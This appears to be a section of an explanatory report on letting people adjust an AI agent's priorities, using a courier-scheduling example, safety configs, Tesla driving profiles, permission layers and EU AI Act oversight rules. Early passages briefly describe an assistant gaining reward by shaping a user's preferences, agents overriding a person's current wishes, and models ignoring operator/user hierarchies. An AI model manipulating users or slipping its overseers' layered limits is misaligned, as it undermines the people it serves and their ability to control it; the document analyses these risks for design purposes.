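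Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This changes nothing in the poet's case, because he would have kept his ambition anyway, so the assistant would still gain by encouraging him. For a dispatcher, the objective would use the weights they would have chosen without any contact with the agent, which are difficult to estimate. This objective also gives the agent no credit for useful influence, such as warning the dispatcher that the vans will run out of power at three o'clock.

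*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must never cause a shutdown request, because an agent should be free to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The paper also defines the desired behaviour for specified circumstances, since different situations may call for different responses to a request.

Some people want an agent to resist their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A dispatcher might similarly set a minimum weight on safety in the morning because they expect pressure to lower it in the afternoon. An agent that always follows the latest instruction defeats the purpose of such an arrangement, but enforcing the arrangement means overriding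 what the person in charge wants now.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, avoids choosing between the earlier and the later person but is very cautious. Suppose the couriers would run schedule B without the agent, and the dispatcher could come to hold any weight from 0 to 1. Switching to A fails the test because a dispatcher who cares only about energy would rate it 2, compared with 6 for B. Switching to C or D fails because a dispatcher who cares only about delivery would rate them 5 and 3, compared with 8 for B. The agent would have to leave the couriers on B.

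These results come from small invented examples in which the researchers know exactly what the person wants and how it can change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often a real system would influence its users. To look for such influence directly, a company could have a separate program that is not optimized for the score produce forecasts for some dispatchers while the agent produces them for the rest. If the two groups settle on clearly different weights, the company can check which forecasts were accurate.

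## Who may set the priorities, and within what limits?

A dispatcher who changes the weight an agent gives to delivery also decides for the drivers who work the schedule, the residents waiting for parcels, and the other road users who share the streets with the vans. These people cannot change the weight themselves. The dispatcher also may not waive some requirements, such as traffic law. Designers therefore have to decide which objectives people may adjust, how far, and who may do it.

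### Four alternatives to a weight

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh any loss of safety, unless safety has all the weight. A designer who wants to rule out that exchange can use one of four other forms:

- A *hard constraint* excludes every policy that fails a condition, and the weights choose among the rest. The agent maximises **w** · **V**(π) subject to V₂(π) ≥ *c*.
- A *threshold* gives an objective credit only up to a target *t*, by counting it as min(V₂(π), *t*).
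- A *strict ordering* is the lexicographic order described earlier, which puts one objective ahead of all the others.
- A *permitted range* limits the weight itself, so that *a* ≤ *w* ≤ *b*.

The table applies them to the four courier schedules, where *w* is the weight on delivery.

| Rule | What the couriers run |
|---|---|
| No limit | D below 0.375, B up to 0.667, A above |
| Energy must be at least 6 | D below 0.375, B above |
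| Energy must be at least 7 | D below 0.5, C above |
| Energy counts only up to 6 | B up to 0.667, A above |
| Energy first, then delivery | D at any weight |
| Energy first, but only up to 6, then delivery | B at any weight |
| Weight on delivery between 0.2 and 0.6 | D below 0.375, B above |

A minimum energy score of 6 rules out schedule A, which scores 2, whatever the weights. With a weight of 0.8 on delivery, A would have won with a total of 8.4 points, but the couriers now run B, which totals 7.6. They run B even if the dispatcher puts all the weight on delivery. A minimum of 7 also rules out B. C, which no weight would select without a minimum, then becomes the best schedule when the weight on delivery is above 0.5.

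The permitted range has the same effect here as the floor of 6, but it limits the setting rather than the result. If the company began recording energy in units twice as large, every energy score would halve and A would overtake B at a weight of 0.5. A dispatcher who set the weight to 0.6 would then get A without breaking any rule. An unconverted floor of 6 would exclude all four schedules, so the company would notice the mistake.

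Floors and orderings can be too blunt. A floor of 6.1 would exclude B over a shortfall nobody would notice. A floor of 9.5 would exclude every schedule, so the designer has to decide what happens in that case. A strict ordering that puts energy first would rank D above a schedule that scored 10 on delivery and 8.9 on energy.

### Layers of permission

A company that uses a commercial AI system rarely sets all the limits itself. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor sets the model's values through training, the organisation that buys it writes prompts and designs workflows, and the user asks questions and judges the answers. Managers are still responsible for decisions, but only the vendor can widen the limits on the advice they receive.

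Suppose the vendor of the courier software sets a floor of 6 on energy and allows weights on delivery from 0.1 to 0.9. The courier company narrows the range to 0.3–0.7 and sets a default of 0.5. The dispatcher can then choose between D and B. If the company tried to allow every weight from 0 to 1, the program would still limit weights to 0.1–0.9, and A would remain unavailable.

AI developers describe a similar structure in their published policies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. Companies that build on its models can change many default behaviours and users can change others, but neither can override the rules at the top. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) lets operators adjust defaults within Anthropic's limits and decide how much users may change. It also sets a few hard constraints that no instruction can lift, such as never helping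 to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

Models do not always respect the layers. In the goal-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues, some models followed the operator's prompt over a conflicting user message, and others did the reverse. The vendor's limits can also block reasonable requests. Park argues that there is a tradeoff between flexibility and safety, so restricting a model to prevent harmful recommendations also rules out some legitimate ones.

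### Safety settings that a company can change

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, argue that one set of safety rules cannot suit everyone. Game developers need violent dialogue, for example, and a publisher in a Muslim country may want stories without alcohol. They train one model to follow a *safety config*, a plain-language description in the system prompt of what the model may and may not write. One config for a game company allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

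An authorised person, such as a game company's safety expert, drafts the config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and returns an interface with the approved version built in, so the company can adjust the config only within the provider's limits. Ordinary users get only this interface and cannot change the config, because someone with direct access to the adjustable model could give it a harmful one.

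To train the model, the researchers sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Allowing or forbidding each one gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turned these into 2,560 written configurations. They then built 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers. An answer lost a few points for using allowed risky content, more for failing to address the request, and the most for including forbidden content.

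The researchers' measure multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the config allows the answer and −1 if it does not. A fight scene with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.9 under the game company's config and −0.9 under a config that forbids violence. A refusal scores zero. The table shows results for configs based on categories the researchers left out of training: weapons, drugs and sexual content.

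| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model with the config and five examples in its prompt | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.141 |
| Trained to follow configs | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |
| Trained, and the same model filters its answers | 36.6% | 4.0% | 0.274 |
| Trained, and GPT-4o filters its answers | 42.8% | 0.0% | 0.364 |

Training doubled the share of useful answers but produced more forbidden ones. Human judges also found that 8% of the trained model's answers to 200 hand-written prompts were helpful but forbidden. The config makes forbidden content less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a limit that must always hold needs a separate check. The zero in the last row overstates how well such a check works, because GPT-4o both filtered the answers and judged the results, and therefore removed exactly the answers it would have marked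 as forbidden.

Models built for this kind of check have since been released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), for instance, reads a company's written policy at run time and judges whether a text complies with it. Zhang and colleagues tested their model but not the review step, so it is unclear how well a provider would spot a harmful config or how many it could review.

### Driving profiles in Tesla's cars

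Millions of drivers already have a control of this kind. Tesla's driver-assistance software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Model S manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five speed profiles.

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives below the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
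| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lane more often |

The driver can switch profiles while driving by rolling a button on the steering wheel, and the car keeps the choice for the next trip. The same button used to set a precise margin for the maximum speed, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. The profiles are simpler to use, but the manual gives no top speed for any of them. The car also accounts for speed limits, other traffic and data from other Teslas.

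In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode. *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that drivers on social media had described cars in this mode exceeding the speed limit. The agency said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic law.

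A larger NHTSA investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), was already under way. It covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of them, the car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. The agency is asking whether such manoeuvres come too suddenly for a driver to intervene, so it does not treat the driver's responsibility as settling the matter. In March 2026 it gave Tesla more time to answer some of its questions.

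NHTSA had been stricter about an earlier setting, which let some cars roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour if no relevant traffic or pedestrians were nearby. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the driver first had to enable this in the profile settings. The feature appeared to violate state laws, and the driver's consent did not make that acceptable. Claims Journal (2022) reports that NHTSA questioned Tesla about it. After two meetings in January 2022, Tesla recalled the software in up to 53,822 cars, although it knew of no crashes.

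European regulators have instead limited how far users can change a setting. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that Tesla drivers in Europe could once set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. An update approved by the Dutch vehicle authority in 2026 cuts the maximum margin to 10% and resets it to zero at the start of every trip, so a driver's choice to speed on one trip no longer carries over to the next. Germany had asked for the 10% cap, while Sweden wants no margin.

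A single control can also loosen a safeguard the user was not thinking about. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes in which Tesla makes its monitoring of drivers less strict in the faster profiles, where they have less time to react. Choosing a faster profile also cancels the car's new slowdown for speed cameras. A designer could instead keep monitoring outside the profiles, as a constraint, so that drivers could choose a pace without weakening the monitoring.

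### When several people disagree

In the courier example, a company could consult five people: three depot managers, an energy manager and a representative of a neglected neighbourhood. It also uses the fairness scores from the previous section (2 for A, 3 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D). Each depot manager gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and energy a weight of 0.2. The energy manager cares only about energy, and the representative only about fairness. The table shows how much each schedule is worth to each person.

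| Schedule | Each depot manager | Energy manager | Neighbourhood | Average of all five | First-choice votes | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 2 | 2 | 5.84 | **3** | 2 |
| B | 7.6 | 6 | 3 | **6.36** | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5.4 | 7 | 8 | 6.24 | 1 | **5.4** |
| D | 4.2 | 9 | 4 | 5.12 | 1 | 4 |

*Averaging* the five sets of weights gives 0.48 for delivery, 0.32 for energy and 0.20 for fairness, which selects B, although B is nobody's first choice. *Voting* selects A, because the three managers outnumber the others. *Protecting the worst-off* selects C, the schedule whose lowest score is highest.

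Each method has weaknesses. Averaging rewards people who exaggerate. If the managers claimed to care only about delivery, the average weights would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the company would run A. Voting lets a stable majority always win, and Vamplew and colleagues add that consulting people takes time. Protecting the worst-off lets one person's low score decide the result, even if everyone else would gain a lot from another choice. It also requires comparing scores that may not mean the same thing to each person.

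Vamplew and colleagues worry that a formula agreed in advance will express the average view and neglect minorities. They describe two compromises from research on fair agents. The *generalised Gini* function sorts people's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest ones more weight:

GGF = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … , with u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … and w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …

Here uᵢ is the *i*-th lowest score, and the weights apply to people instead of objectives. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on u₁ protects only the worst-off person. In the example, counting the lowest score twice changes the choice from B (5.8) to C (6.1).

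The *Nash welfare* function multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root of the product. It also ranks C first, with 6.15 against 6.02 for B. Its advantage is that nobody gains influence by scaling up all their scores. If the neighbourhood's representative doubled all their scores, the highest average would move from B to C, but the Nash ranking would stay the same.

A company could also set a floor, a minimum score that an option must get from every person. A floor of 5 leaves only C. A floor of 3 leaves B, C and D, and the company could still choose among them by average or vote. When Vamplew and colleagues wrote their overview in 2024, they knew of no agent that both pursued several values and combined different people's priorities over them.

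### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that assigns work on the basis of people's individual behaviour, so a courier program that ranked drivers by their past speed could be one. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

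- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars are largely outside Article 14 because the EU approves vehicles under separate rules.

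A slider alone would probably not satisfy the article. The courier slider gives the dispatcher one way to intervene, but every position sends the vans out on some schedule, so it cannot be used to stop them. It also cannot be used to reverse a single bad assignment, such as a parcel given to a driver whose battery is nearly empty. The dispatcher would need a stop button, a way to override individual assignments, and a display showing what each setting does and where the system performs poorly. The company would also have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Article 26 requires.

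Permitted ranges also have a legal use. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. If the provider tests the whole range of weights beforehand, a dispatcher who adjusts them within that range is unlikely to trigger a new assessment.

### What a change should leave behind

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. It does not list changes of priority as a separate item. To reconstruct a change afterwards, an investigator would need to know:

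- who made it, in what role, and any reason they gave;
- when they asked for it and when it took effect;
- the old and new settings, and the limits in force at the time;
- which policy ran before and after, and in which software version;
- the scores earned up to then, and any forecast the person saw;
- whether the system refused the request or cut it back to a limit.

Recording the policy before and after would protect a dispatcher whose change left the couriers on the same schedule.

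Investigators may overlook settings. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for 33 details about each reported incident, including the software version, the local time and whether the car issued an alert. It does not ask which speed profile the driver had selected, although the vehicle logs it also demands may show it. For crashes, NHTSA asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, but the driver may have chosen the profile days earlier, since the car keeps it from trip to trip. A log that recorded only changes would not show the profile for that drive, so the system should also record the setting in force at the start of every run.
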